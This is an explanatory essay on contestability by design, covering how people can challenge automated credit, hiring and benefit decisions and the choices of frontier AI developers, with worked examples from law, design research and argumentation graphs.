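# Contestability by design: challenging automated decisions and the choices of frontier AI developers

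## What it means to be able to challenge a decision

A decision system is contestable if people can challenge its decisions, get an answer, and have a decision changed if the challenge succeeds. Lawyers and software designers mostly use the term for automated decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan, a benefit payment or a job interview, and who is visited by a fraud inspector. Contestability by design means building ways to challenge decisions into a system and its development from the start, instead of adding an appeal afterwards. Some writers now apply the idea to the companies that build the most capable AI models, whose choices affect a great many people at once.

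A Finnish case shows most of what challenging a decision involves. In July 2015 a man in his thirties, living in a sparsely populated part of the country, tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him. When he asked why, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first said it didn't have to give reasons, then said it had relied on a rating from an outside scoring service. He went to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year. The man had no payment defaults, so the scoring service had given him points for his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue, based on how common bad credit records were in each group, and nobody had looked at his income. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018 a tribunal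 found discrimination, prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the ban.

The man needed four things to get that far. He had to know that there was a decision about him. The refusal was plain, but he learned of the score's role in it only because he asked. He had to know the grounds, and the company's first reply would have led many people to give up. He had to know whom to ask, first inside the company and then outside it. Finally, he needed somebody who could change the outcome. The tribunal could forbid the method, but it ruled more than two and a half years after he wanted the building materials.

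The company again failed to meet the second of these needs. EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) describes a separate complaint, after which a different Finnish official ordered the company to tell the complainant what logic its automated credit decisions followed. The official also found that the company's standard notices did not let applicants understand the grounds for those decisions.

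A letter can explain how to object to a decision and still leave out things people need to contest it. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and showed them a mock letter from their city about an illegal holiday rental. The letter disclosed that the city used an AI system, gave a telephone number and six weeks to object, and pointed to a public register for details. But it invited the caller to explain "this violation", as if the finding were settled, and named nobody who could withdraw the warning. The interviewees wanted help understanding the decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible. The case was imagined, because Amsterdam, whose plans inspired the letter, had not put the system into use.

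### The people involved

The decision subject is the person a decision is about, here the credit applicant. Svea Ekonomi, the lender, was the organisation that made the decision. The scoring service was the system developer, or close to it, because it built and ran the software the lender relied on. A human reviewer is someone with the authority and information to change a decision, and no such person appears in the Finnish case until after it left the company. The ombudsman and the tribunal were outside parties.

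It matters who does what in an automated decision, because errors arise in different places. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) uses "system" to include people and policies as well as software, and describes how it can go wrong. A developer may have trained the software on biased or irrelevant data, or translated the legal rule into code badly. The organisation's file on the person may be incomplete. An official may misread an unclear recommendation. A probabilistic tool will also get some cases wrong even when everyone has done their job properly. A reviewer at the organisation can usually correct a file but not retrain a supplier's model, so a right to human review is worth much less when the fault is in the model.

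The division of labour also lets each party say that another is responsible. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 real challenges to AI systems. In one, job applicants sued Workday, which sells software for screening candidates, and Workday argued that it only supplied a tool and that the employers did the hiring. A court rejected the argument, though the case was still unresolved when the study appeared.

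Pi and colleagues sort the challengers into four groups: affected individuals; public-interest groups; unions, professional bodies and employees; and regulators. They count regulators, who normally hold power over companies, as challengers when gaps in the law or a company's location abroad prevent them from enforcing their decisions.

### Why legal systems allow challenge

The usual reason for letting people challenge decisions is that it corrects errors. A decision-maker who hears from the person affected has more information and has tested it. Landau and colleagues add that a single challenge can expose a fault throughout a system. This matters more with software than with a human official, because software applies the same rule to every applicant. Svea Ekonomi's representative said that the ruling concerned the whole industry that uses statistical scoring.

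Judges have given further reasons, as a British prison case shows. Osborn was released from prison on licence in 2009 and recalled the same day for allegedly breaking his curfew. He blamed the prison for releasing him late. The Parole Board considered his case on paper and refused him an oral hearing. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2013. Lord Reed, who gave the judgment, based fairness on more than accuracy, and Administrative Law Matters' *The Basis of Fairness in Administrative Law* (2013) discusses his two other grounds. The first is respect, because people who have no say in a decision about them feel a justified sense of injustice. UK Supreme Court's *Booth v Parole Board* (2013), the same judgment under another prisoner's name, recognises the prisoner's "legitimate interest in being able to participate". The second is restraint of power, because officials who must listen to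 people with something relevant to say are more likely to act within the law.

These reasons lead to different conclusions when a challenge would probably change nothing. A hearing would be a waste of time if its only purpose were accuracy, but respect for the person would still require one. Edelman (2015), in *Why Do We Have Rules of Procedural Fairness?*, points out that English law has taken both positions. Lord Reed held that a decision taken without a hearing that fairness requires cannot stand, whatever difference the hearing might have made. Two years later Parliament told the courts to refuse a remedy where the outcome would very likely have been much the same, except in cases of exceptional public interest. The dispute matters for automated decisions because an organisation with an accurate model can say of almost any case that a hearing would make no difference. Edelman quotes an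 old judicial reply to this argument, that many cases that seemed open-and-shut turned out not to be.

A fourth reason is public acceptance. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) builds on this, arguing that people judge power by whether it follows rules they recognise and gives them a credible way to have decisions reconsidered, and that a system can perform well and still fail that test. An example from Edelman shows that acceptance is only one good reason among several. In it, a judge in a wholly secret trial discovers that the main witness is the judge's own spouse. The public could never find out, so acceptance is not at risk, yet the judge plainly ought to step down.

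### From fair hearings to software design

The idea is much older than the computer. English courts long ago settled on two rules, that nobody should judge their own case and that the decision-maker must hear the other side. In 1723, in Dr Bentley's case against the University of Cambridge, a judge traced the second rule to Genesis, where God questions Adam before sentencing him. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court applied due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, to welfare after New York City had stopped a man's payments without a full hearing. A federal advisory committee set up in 1972 to study computer databases argued for a right to correct inaccurate records, according to the lecture slides *Contestability and Law*. European data-protection law went further. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, lets people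 contest certain decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) traces designers' work on contestability back to Hirsch and colleagues in 2017. Almada argued in 2019 that people should be able to contest design choices before a system goes into use, and in 2022 Alfrink and colleagues included ways to challenge a system throughout its life. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual legal right to contest AI decisions in the United States, where most proposals had favoured regulating systems as a whole.

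Researchers have not agreed on how much the term "contestability" should cover. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) limits it to reversing a decision that the person thinks is incorrect, which makes it easier to define precisely and to build. Almada's broader definition includes the choices behind the decision. Only the broader definition covers an objection to how a company trains its models, because there is no decision about the person objecting that could be reversed.

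### Frontier developers and their choices

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. California legally defined the term in SB 53, which its governor signed in September 2025. The law applies to those who "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a frontier model is designed for generality of output, can be adapted to a wide range of tasks, and is trained on broad data with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,000 years to complete that many.

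Training choices include what data to use, what behaviour to reward, and whether to begin a larger training run. Deployment choices include when to release a model, who may use it, what it should refuse to do, and whether to publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that anyone can run it. Many companies also set out principles for their models' behaviour in documents sometimes called "constitutions". Abiri regards these documents, and the safety layers around the models, as global rules for speech and access that no public body has authorised.

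People already challenge AI developers' choices. In cases collected by Pi and colleagues, copyright holders who sued Anthropic over its training data obtained compensation and a change in practice, and Character.AI, a chatbot company, introduced age checks after lawsuits over harm to teenagers. The 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems, also in the collection, failed. Pi and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the harms had not yet happened and the demand went against the commercial direction of the whole industry. They chose their cases for variety and good documentation, so the collection cannot show how often challenges succeed. But the copyright holders, unlike the letter's signatories, had a definite loss and a court that could enforce their claim, which may help explain the different outcomes.

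### Accountability and command

Accountability means being answerable to someone who can demand reasons, undo a choice or impose a penalty. Bovens gives the standard account in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. One party must explain and justify its conduct to another, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the first party may then face consequences. Command is the power to decide what another body must do.

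An auditor can challenge a manager's decisions but cannot make them. For example, an auditor can ask why a company valued a warehouse as it did, and can decline to approve the accounts, but the manager decides whether to sell the warehouse. The international ethics code of IESBA (2025) bars audit firms from taking on management responsibilities for a client, which it describes as "controlling, leading and directing an entity". Its examples include setting strategy, dismissing staff and deciding which of the auditor's own recommendations to carry out. Auditors may give advice, provided that the client's management makes the decisions. One concern is that auditors who had helped to run a company would end up checking their own work.

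A tribunal has more power than an auditor because it can forbid a practice, which brings it closer to managing the company. Svea Ekonomi's country manager objected to the Finnish ruling on this ground, arguing that no outside body should be able to define a lender's credit criteria. He had a point, since the company could no longer refuse credit on group statistics alone. But the tribunal did not choose the company's borrowers or design its next scoring method, and the company could still assess applicants in many lawful ways.

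Some of a frontier developer's choices are much harder for outsiders to challenge than a credit score without taking over the decision. A lender that loses one scoring method can pick another. But if an outside body cancels the release of a model, the company may have no option except to hold the model back, in which case the outside body has in practice made the decision.

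## Contestability compared with explanation, recourse and human oversight

Writers on automated decisions disagree about what counts as a challenge. The definition matters because it partly determines whether a power to challenge becomes a power to decide. Some writers mean a professional correcting software, while others mean something close to a court case. Organisations also offer explanations, advice and human checks, which can look like ways of contesting a decision but often aren't.

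### Three definitions

Hirsch and colleagues, whose 2017 work began the design research on contestability, described it as "humans challenging machine predictions". They were developing software that rated how psychotherapists delivered therapy. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) explain in *Conceptualising Contestability* that the therapists needed to be able to correct errors and record disagreement, in case somebody used the ratings "as a blunt assessment tool". To make that possible, Hirsch and colleagues recommended testing the model for accuracy, showing how it reached a rating and how confident it was, training users, and monitoring for faults after launch.

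The therapist in that project was both an expert user and the person the software rated. Most decision subjects are not experts and never see the software. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) therefore distinguishes "contestability", meaning features that help experts question a system they work with, from "contestation", the means by which decision subjects challenge a result. *Shaping Our Tools*, by Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, also concerns professionals. It argues that approaches built on contestability would keep doctors more actively engaged with decision software than existing laws and professional standards do. Even if that is right, a doctor's freedom to overrule the software helps a patient only if the patient can get the doctor to exercise it. The definition from Hirsch and colleagues does not require anyone to reply to the person affected.

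In *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, Sarra (2020) takes contesting a decision to mean an argued exchange about its substance, ending in a judgment. In Roman law, *litis contestatio* was the point at which the parties called witnesses and fixed what the judge had to decide. A reply is central to Sarra's account, so the organisation must hear the person, let them bring evidence, and give an impartial answer. It is not enough for the person to state an opinion or ask for a human to step in. Sarra also distinguishes contesting a decision from objecting, which means asking the organisation to stop processing one's data rather than disputing the result.

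Sarra's definition is deliberately demanding, because organisations that profit from automation can be expected to pay for the disputes it causes. But Sarra wants these disputes settled inside the organisation, more quickly and less formally than in court, and a company's own staff seem unlikely to be impartial about the company's decision. The people affected may well notice this. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, cite research in which people considered an appeal less fair if the original decision-maker heard it.

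*Conceptualising Contestability* examines what people expect of contestability. In 2019 the Australian government proposed ethical principles for AI, including that anyone affected by an algorithm should have an efficient process for challenging its "use or output". Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 of the public responses, from companies, universities, community groups and others. Respondents disagreed on whether contestability was valuable in itself or only as a means to fairness or accountability. Most imagined it as an appeal after the decision, much like an appeal against a human decision. The process that emerged from the analysis requires settling beforehand which decisions people can contest, who may contest them, who is accountable, and what kind of review follows.

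This account can include people the other two leave out. Some respondents wanted class actions, or wanted advocates to be able to act for people who lacked the means. Victoria's information commissioner suggested that people an algorithm might affect in future should also have a say. But the account leaves its four questions open. Where the government gives no guidance, Lyons and colleagues expect the decision-maker to write the rules, and a company could answer all four so narrowly that hardly anybody could bring a challenge.

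### Present without contestability

Explanation is the easiest of the neighbouring ideas to confuse with contestability, because people usually need an explanation to challenge a decision, as the Finnish applicant did. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a loan applicant whose lender tells her that it refused her because her credit history is too short and her debts are too high for her income. She now understands the refusal, but she can't check the figures behind it, compare herself with similar applicants, or find out whether a correction would change the answer.

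Recourse is advice on how to get a better result next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. Such advice helps people plan, because they learn what a decision depends on, but it does not question the rejection. If the software had overlooked an internship already on the applicant's CV, the advice would still be to do another. Recourse concerns a future decision and assumes that the organisation and the applicant are cooperating, whereas contestability concerns a past decision over which they may well be opponents.

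Under human oversight, someone reviews the decision, but the decision subject may have no part in the review. Sarra describes a qualified employee who checks that the system worked properly and confirms or changes the outcome without any real dialogue with the person concerned. The employee may catch a technical fault, but if the software worked correctly on a false record, the person who could have pointed out the error had no chance to do so.

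Participation usually comes earlier than contestation. Almada proposed that a representative group of the people affected by a system should help design it, so that fewer of them would need to contest it later. Suppose a lender invites former applicants to help choose which facts to count, and changes its plans after hearing them. Two years later it refuses an applicant who was not in the group. She still can't contest the decision, because the lender has no procedure for reconsidering refusals.

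### A refusal based on a false record

An honest explanation can steer somebody away from a mistake. In an invented example, a lender approves a loan if twice the applicant's income (in thousands) minus their debt ratio (the percentage of income that goes on repaying debts) is at least 40. The lender's file lists one applicant's income as 30 and her debt ratio as 35, so her score is 2 × 30 − 35 = 25, and the lender refuses her.

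When she asks why, the lender sends a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what facts would have changed the result. An income of 37.5 would have been enough, because 2 × 37.5 − 35 = 40. The explanation is correct, and it would be useful recourse for an applicant whose file was accurate.

Her file is inaccurate because it still counts a loan that she has repaid. Her true debt ratio is 15 and her true score is 2 × 30 − 15 = 45, so she qualified all along. But the lender's letter is about income and gives her no reason to ask about debt. She may spend years trying to earn another 7,500 a year. If she succeeds, she will get the loan, but the false entry will still be in her file the next time she applies for something.

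The lender could have sent another, equally true explanation, that a debt ratio of 20 or less is enough at an income of 30. An applicant who knows that her ratio is 15 would then see that the lender had the wrong figure. Methods for producing these explanations usually search for the smallest change that reverses the result, and which change is smallest depends on how they measure it. Here the income would have to rise by a quarter and the debt ratio fall by more than two-fifths, so a method that compares percentages would choose income.

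Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank has the wrong debt ratio for a mortgage applicant. Such errors are more or less random, so nobody can design the explanations to catch them. They think the bank should instead show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct. This would cost the bank little, and in the example a single line giving the debt ratio as 35 would probably be enough. They say this guarantees that any error will come to light, which seems too hopeful, since many people don't know their own debt ratio or how a bank calculates it.

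### Evidence to reopen a case and evidence to win it

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for the evidence used to challenge a decision. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that somebody ought to review the decision. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. They count a decision as contestable if the challenger has information that meets the triggering standard.

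In the loan example, a letter from another bank confirming that she had paid off the old loan would be enough to trigger a review, but the lender would still have to recalculate her score before changing its decision. If her true debt ratio were 22, her score would be 38 and the refusal would stand, even though the file had been wrong. Because the lender has the file and the formula, most applicants with a good case would fail if they had to prove all of it before anyone reviewed it.

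*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* focuses on the overturn standard, and seeks evidence that should make a decision-maker reverse a decision by its own principles. For example, a lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay. It can't observe this, so it estimates the probability from the facts in its records and approves applicants whose probability is above a chosen cut-off. Its decision can be wrong about the person, as when a rejected applicant would have repaid. It can also be wrong about the facts, if a proper assessment of them would have put the probability on the other side of the cut-off.

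Ordinary explanations rarely establish either kind of mistake. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with an income of 37.4 and approves one with an income of 37.5, and both have a debt ratio of 35. Even if everybody agrees that two such similar people should get the same answer, this shows only that one of the decisions is wrong, and it could be the approval. The paper proves similar results for methods that estimate how strongly each fact influenced the outcome, or identify which facts were enough to determine it. Combined with sound human intuitions, these explanations can reveal a mistake somewhere near the applicant's case. But most models make mistakes somewhere, so this is weak evidence that any particular decision is wrong.

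The paper proposes three kinds of evidence as strong enough. One is disagreement between equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, so models that perform equally well overall can differ about an individual. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about this applicant, provided that the recorded facts are accurate. This is a good argument for telling people how much the models disagree, but a less convincing reason to reverse a refusal, because most of the models would refuse too. A split like this seems to meet the triggering standard but not the overturn standard.

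False information about the applicant is much stronger evidence. If she proves that her debt ratio is 15, and the lender's own formula then approves her, the lender can defend the refusal only by rejecting its formula. To make that argument, she needs to see her record and run the formula with the corrected figure, which the paper calls "what-if" access. The argument assumes that the formula is correct, so it doesn't help someone whose record is accurate but who thinks the formula is bad.

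The remaining kind is evidence that the system never considered. For example, a student flagged for cheating by software might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts of the essay. The paper proves that considering more evidence cannot increase wrong decisions on average, but only if the decision-maker makes the best possible prediction from the available evidence. In practice, a model trained on exam answers cannot assess handwritten notes, so the student has to persuade a person, and the paper acknowledges that this usually means a negotiation.

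### In defence of counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues, who popularized counterfactual explanations in 2017, argued that these explanations would help people contest decisions as well as adapt to them. They are easy to produce, ordinary people can understand them, and a company can provide them without revealing how its model works. They also show which facts mattered. The criticisms above apply best to challenges that a prediction was inaccurate, and less well to claims of discrimination.

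If a rejected job applicant learns that she would have got an interview had she been white, she can object to race making any difference at all, without having to work out which of two similar cases the model got wrong. The Finnish credit case rested on very similar grounds, since the man would have got his credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* deliberately leaves such ethical objections aside, so its results don't count against using counterfactual explanations to show discrimination.

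It can be hard to get the right explanation. Advice on recourse leaves out race, sex and age because people can't change them to get a loan, but discrimination claims often depend on these facts. Huang and Grote point out that a model might reject a woman who is not white, and would still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but would accept a white man with the same record. Testing each fact separately would not reveal this. With ten facts of this kind, each with one alternative, there are 1,023 combinations to try. A company that chooses which explanation to send also has good reason to choose one that won't help a person challenge the decision.

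Huang and Grote propose letting the decision subject put several hypothetical cases to the model, choosing the facts she is suspicious about. Because people won't always know what to be suspicious about, they also propose case workers who know the system and the law. They give the example of Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down for low-skilled service jobs after a personality test. He might not have guessed that his condition affected his score. A case worker who knew his history could have suggested checking how the test affected his application, and his good reports from earlier jobs would then have helped to show that the test predicted his work poorly.

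This rescues counterfactual explanations but gives up what made them attractive, as Huang and Grote more or less admit. Case workers cost money. Unlimited questions could let someone reconstruct the model or work out private information about other people, so the questions would have to be limited, which makes it easier to miss the evidence. People who are already well off would probably be best at using what they learned to improve their chances. Still, some critics would prefer to have experts certify a model as safe for everyone, which gives the individual no role.

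### A right to evidence

Stewart goes further and argues that people should have a legal right to test a system that has decided against them, which the proposal calls counterfactual interrogation. Within 30 days of a decision, a person could request access to a copy of the model version that made it and try up to 50 changes to their own details. They would see the resulting scores but not the workings of the model. In Stewart's example, hiring software gives a 58-year-old woman a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. This result would not get her the job, but it would give her grounds for an appeal, and the employer would have to explain why the year mattered so much. Like Huang and Grote, Stewart would require less evidence to start a review than to win it.

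Stewart supports the argument with a collection of 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Among those with a result, challengers who had access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those without it in 1 of 11. Among challengers with access, the success rate was almost the same whether the organisation had explained its decision well, badly or not at all.

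These figures are weak evidence. Stewart concedes that lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, that courts may be more likely to grant access in strong cases, and that the data therefore don't show that access causes success. One person did all the coding, and another table in the same paper lists 13 cases without access that succeeded or failed, instead of 11. The coding rule is a bigger problem. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were general. People with specific claims are more likely to win anyway, so the rule builds some of the result into the data.

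Stewart's better argument for the right is about fairness and doesn't depend on the figures. People should lose only if the evidence is against them, but someone who never sees the evidence can lose even with a good case. The loan applicant had a winning case, but she could win only if someone showed her one number.

One objection is that people would use the tests to game the system. Stewart replies that 50 attempts are too few to map a complicated model, and that in the United States testers have posed as tenants and buyers to detect housing discrimination since 1968, though Stewart acknowledges that those are trained testers, not people looking for a flat. The 50-attempt limit would not protect a simple rule. An applicant who knew that the lender in the example added up income and debt in fixed proportions could work out the scoring formula from her own score and two more tests. That may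 not matter much as long as the lender verifies incomes, because knowing the formula doesn't change an applicant's income. Companies could also cheat by making the test copy behave better than the real system, and Stewart wants unannounced inspections to prevent this.

### Challenging the data, the rule or the use of a system

The loan applicant objected to the false record, not to the lender's formula. Other applicants might object to the formula, and someone else might object to the lender using a formula at all. These challenges need different evidence and have different consequences if they succeed.

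| What the person challenges | What they might argue in the loan example | Evidence they would need | What changes if they win |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data | "My debt ratio is 15, not 35." | Their own record and proof of the correct figure | The lender recalculates one score |
| The rule | "Savings should count, and the pass mark is too high." | Results for many applicants, and the lender's reasons | The lender rescores everybody near the line |
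| The use of the system | "No formula should decide this by itself." | Effects on everybody concerned, and the alternatives | The lender stops or limits automated decisions |

A person can often challenge data without help, using their own documents, but rules are harder to challenge. Several respondents in the Australian consultation pointed out that individuals struggle to see bias from their own case, or to question the data that trained a model. Deakin University thought that challenging the design of an algorithm might need new institutions for collective action. Evidence from one person's file is also less useful for challenging a rule. An applicant with an accurate score of 38 may think the pass mark should be 35, but to show it she would need to know how often people with scores like hers repay.

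Huang and Grote would not call the other two kinds of challenge contestability. They treat whether an organisation should use a model as a question of "justification". This question concerns everyone the model might be used to judge, and the answer depends on the model's overall record, which few ordinary people have the statistical training to assess. They also think the burden of proof should differ. A person who contests a decision has to find the error, whereas developers and organisations have to show that a model is reliable enough to use. This division is sensible because it spares individuals a task most of them could not do.

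But it would leave the people affected with too little to do, as an Australian welfare scheme known as robodebt suggests. For four years the government matched welfare payments against tax records and automatically sent people demands for money. The letters pressed people to prove that they owed nothing, although the government was responsible for proving the debt. As Lyons and colleagues recount, some of them appealed to a tribunal and won, on grounds that applied to the whole scheme. The government kept using the scheme, and only after people brought a class action did it admit that the system was unlawful and agree to refund the money. Many others had never contested their debts.

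People who won individual appeals no longer had to pay, but their appeals did not stop more letters from going out. An appeals process can even help keep a bad system running. Lyons and colleagues cite research by the AI Now Institute, which found that governments had resisted reform by claiming that ordinary appeals were enough to correct any errors.

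## Building systems whose decisions can be challenged

Developers can most easily correct a fault like robodebt's before the system goes into use. In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), Almada argues that people are properly protected only if developers provide for challenge at every stage of a system's life. Almada finds it unclear which decisions the existing legal right to human intervention covers. The right is also hard to use because people may lack the information they need and the human who intervenes may be biased too.

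Intervention also comes late, after developers have chosen which facts to record, how to sort them into categories, and what to predict. Suppose a city's benefits software treats everyone registered at an address as one household and adds up their incomes. An official can make an exception for an applicant who has a lodger, but the software will make the same mistake for the next applicant with a lodger. The developers could have prevented this with almost no effort if somebody had mentioned lodgers while they were deciding what "household" meant.

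Almada's minimum for systems already in use, as quoted in *Designing for Contestation*, is that users and third parties can "effectively seek human intervention in a given automated decision". Almada also wants debate about data and modelling during development, of a kind that design researchers call "agonistic". *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) traces this ideal to the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who regards conflict as a normal and useful part of democracy. Participants must agree on a procedure for handling their disagreements, but they need not reach a consensus.

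### A framework drawn from 19 papers

In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) collected advice on building AI systems whose decisions can be challenged. They searched for papers from 2016 to 2021 that discussed AI, design and contestability (or a synonym such as "dispute"), then checked the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, until they had 19 sources. They picked out every passage describing something an organisation could do, and grouped these into five system features and six development practices.

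| Feature | Who uses it, and against whom | In the benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Developers, to limit what the software can do by itself | The software may not refuse anyone without a second check |
| Interactive controls | Officials, and sometimes decision subjects, against the software's result | A caseworker removes the lodger's income |
| Explanations | Decision subjects, against the city | The applicant sees which incomes the software added up |
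| Requests for human review | Decision subjects or their representatives, against the city's decision | The applicant objects and sends the rental contract |
| Tools for scrutiny | Decision subjects and outside groups, against the system as a whole | A tenants' association examines refusal rates and design documents |

The practices follow the order of development, starting with ex-ante safeguards. Developers anticipate harms, make contestability a condition for accepting the finished system, and sometimes seek certification. Alfrink and colleagues are doubtful about certificates, which are usually voluntary and sold for profit. While choosing data and designing the model, developers hold the adversarial debate with the people affected. They then test the system and collect feedback, leaving enough time and money to act on it before launch. After launch, they monitor results for unfairness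 and misuse, and treat corrections and appeals as signs that something is wrong. Throughout the process, developers mitigate risk, mostly by teaching people what the system can and cannot do, and third parties such as regulators and civil society groups provide oversight.

The framework is a good checklist, but the evidence behind it is thin. Fourteen of the 19 sources discuss human review, but only two are cited for built-in safeguards in the summary table. Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that many of the papers make untested recommendations. They also assume a person has time to step in, which rules out systems such as self-driving cars.

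### One benefits decision from start to finish

Suppose a city pays a rent supplement to households with incomes of no more than €2,000 a month. An applicant has €1,400, including what her lodger pays her, and the lodger earns €900. The software adds the two incomes, gets €2,300, and refuses her.

A contestable system would already have recorded this decision. Alfrink and colleagues say the log should include the inputs, the state of the model, and the decision rules in force at the time. Here it would contain both incomes and where each came from, the software's version number, and the rule "refuse if household income exceeds €2,000". If the city updated the software next month, nobody could reproduce the old result without the version number. Alfrink and colleagues think even an internal log would be a large improvement on common practice.

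The applicant then gets a notice that software made the decision. It lists the incomes the software counted, the rule it applied, and the steps for objecting. Because the €900 appears separately, she can see what went wrong and sends in the rental contract.

The reviewer loads the logged version of the software, enters the logged inputs and gets €2,300 again, so there was no technical fault. But the city's written policy defines a household as people who share their living costs, and the contract shows that the lodger does not. The reviewer removes the €900 and issues a new decision granting the supplement from the date of the application. A reviewer who saw only the software's screen would probably have confirmed the refusal.

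Having corrected one decision, the city can now search its log for every refusal in which the software added the incomes of unrelated adults. It might find 340, of which perhaps 12 led to an objection. The city can reopen the other 328 cases without waiting for anyone to object, which is what robodebt's victims needed. The developers then add a question about lodgers to the application form and change the rule in the software.

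They could not do that if the written policy itself counted lodgers, because the developers would then have applied it correctly. For this reason, *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024) describes five routes for challenge in a public system. People can appeal a decision, take part in developing the software, or take part in making the policy. For the other two routes, someone has to look for patterns across the appeals and report them to the developers and to the politicians who set the policy. Alfrink found that Amsterdam's efforts concentrated on individual appeals and participation in development, and that the other routes were weak.

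### Catching errors before anyone objects

One of the framework's built-in safeguards is a second automated system, run by someone outside the organisation, that checks every decision. When the two systems disagree, a person reviews the case. If each system gets 5 percent of 10,000 decisions wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about 25 cases and exactly one in about 950. Staff who review those 950 cases will see about 475 of the first system's 500 errors without having to review the other 9,050 decisions.

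Comparing the two systems reveals far fewer errors if they make the same mistakes. If both were trained on the same old case files, they might share 400 of the 500 errors, and a comparison would reveal only the other 100. In the rent supplement example, a second system that also relied on the population register would have produced the same refusal. The outside system therefore needs different data or a different method, as well as a different owner.

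Another approach is to write down the norms a decision must satisfy, so that software can check the decision against them. Henin and Le Métayer's 2021 article, one of the framework's sources, distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. An explanation describes how the system reached a result, and a justification shows why the result is good by a standard from outside the system. Without an outside standard, an organisation could defend any result by pointing to its own model. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that refuses a loan because of the applicant's age. The applicant's age explains the refusal, but under anti-discrimination law the lender must also show that it followed a legitimate policy, such as requiring borrowers to finish repaying before retirement.

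The city's policy is easy to put in a form that software can check:

- The city may refuse an applicant only if household income exceeds €2,000.
- Household income is the sum of the incomes of all household members.
- A person is a household member only if they share living costs with the applicant.

A program that compared the refusal with these statements would find nothing in the log about shared living costs. The city would have no justification for counting the €900, and the program could stop the refusal before it went out. This check works because the city's rule is explicit. As Henin and Le Métayer point out, nobody can describe a machine-learning model in formal logic like this, so its operators have to rely on statistical tests, such as comparing how often it wrongly refuses different groups. Such tests can show that a model is unfair in general, but they cannot justify a particular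 refusal.

### Disputes as graphs of arguments

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that software should itself take part in disputes over its decisions. They say the system needs ways to explain its results and correct itself, the challenger needs grounds for the challenge, and both need a way to exchange these explanations and grounds. Their example is a lender whose rules grant loans only to people in continuous employment and treat any career break as an interruption. An applicant who took parental leave can object to the refusal, to the reasoning that led from her leave to the refusal, or to the requirement of continuous employment. To object to the reasoning, she needs to see the rule, because an explanation that only named career breaks as an important factor would not tell her that the lender treats parental leave like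 any other break. If she wins, the lender adds an exception to the rule.

Computational argumentation is a set of methods for working out which claims survive a dispute. The claims form a graph, in which some attack others and some lend support. The rent supplement case might look like this:

| Argument | Put forward by | Attacks | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: The household has €2,300, so it does not qualify | City | | The refusal |
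| B: The other adult is a lodger, so only €1,400 counts | Applicant | A | |
| C: The register lists him at the address, so he belongs to the household | City | B | A |
| D: A contract shows that he rents a room | Applicant | C | B |

A simple way to evaluate the graph is to accept every argument that nothing attacks, reject whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeat. Nothing attacks D, so the program accepts D and rejects C. C was the only argument attacking B, so the program then accepts B and rejects A, and the refusal is no longer justified. If the city then shows that the applicant signed the contract after applying, this new argument defeats D. The program now accepts C, rejects B and accepts A, so the refusal stands. The support links show what each piece of evidence is for. Without the contract, for example, the applicant has only her word that the man is a lodger.

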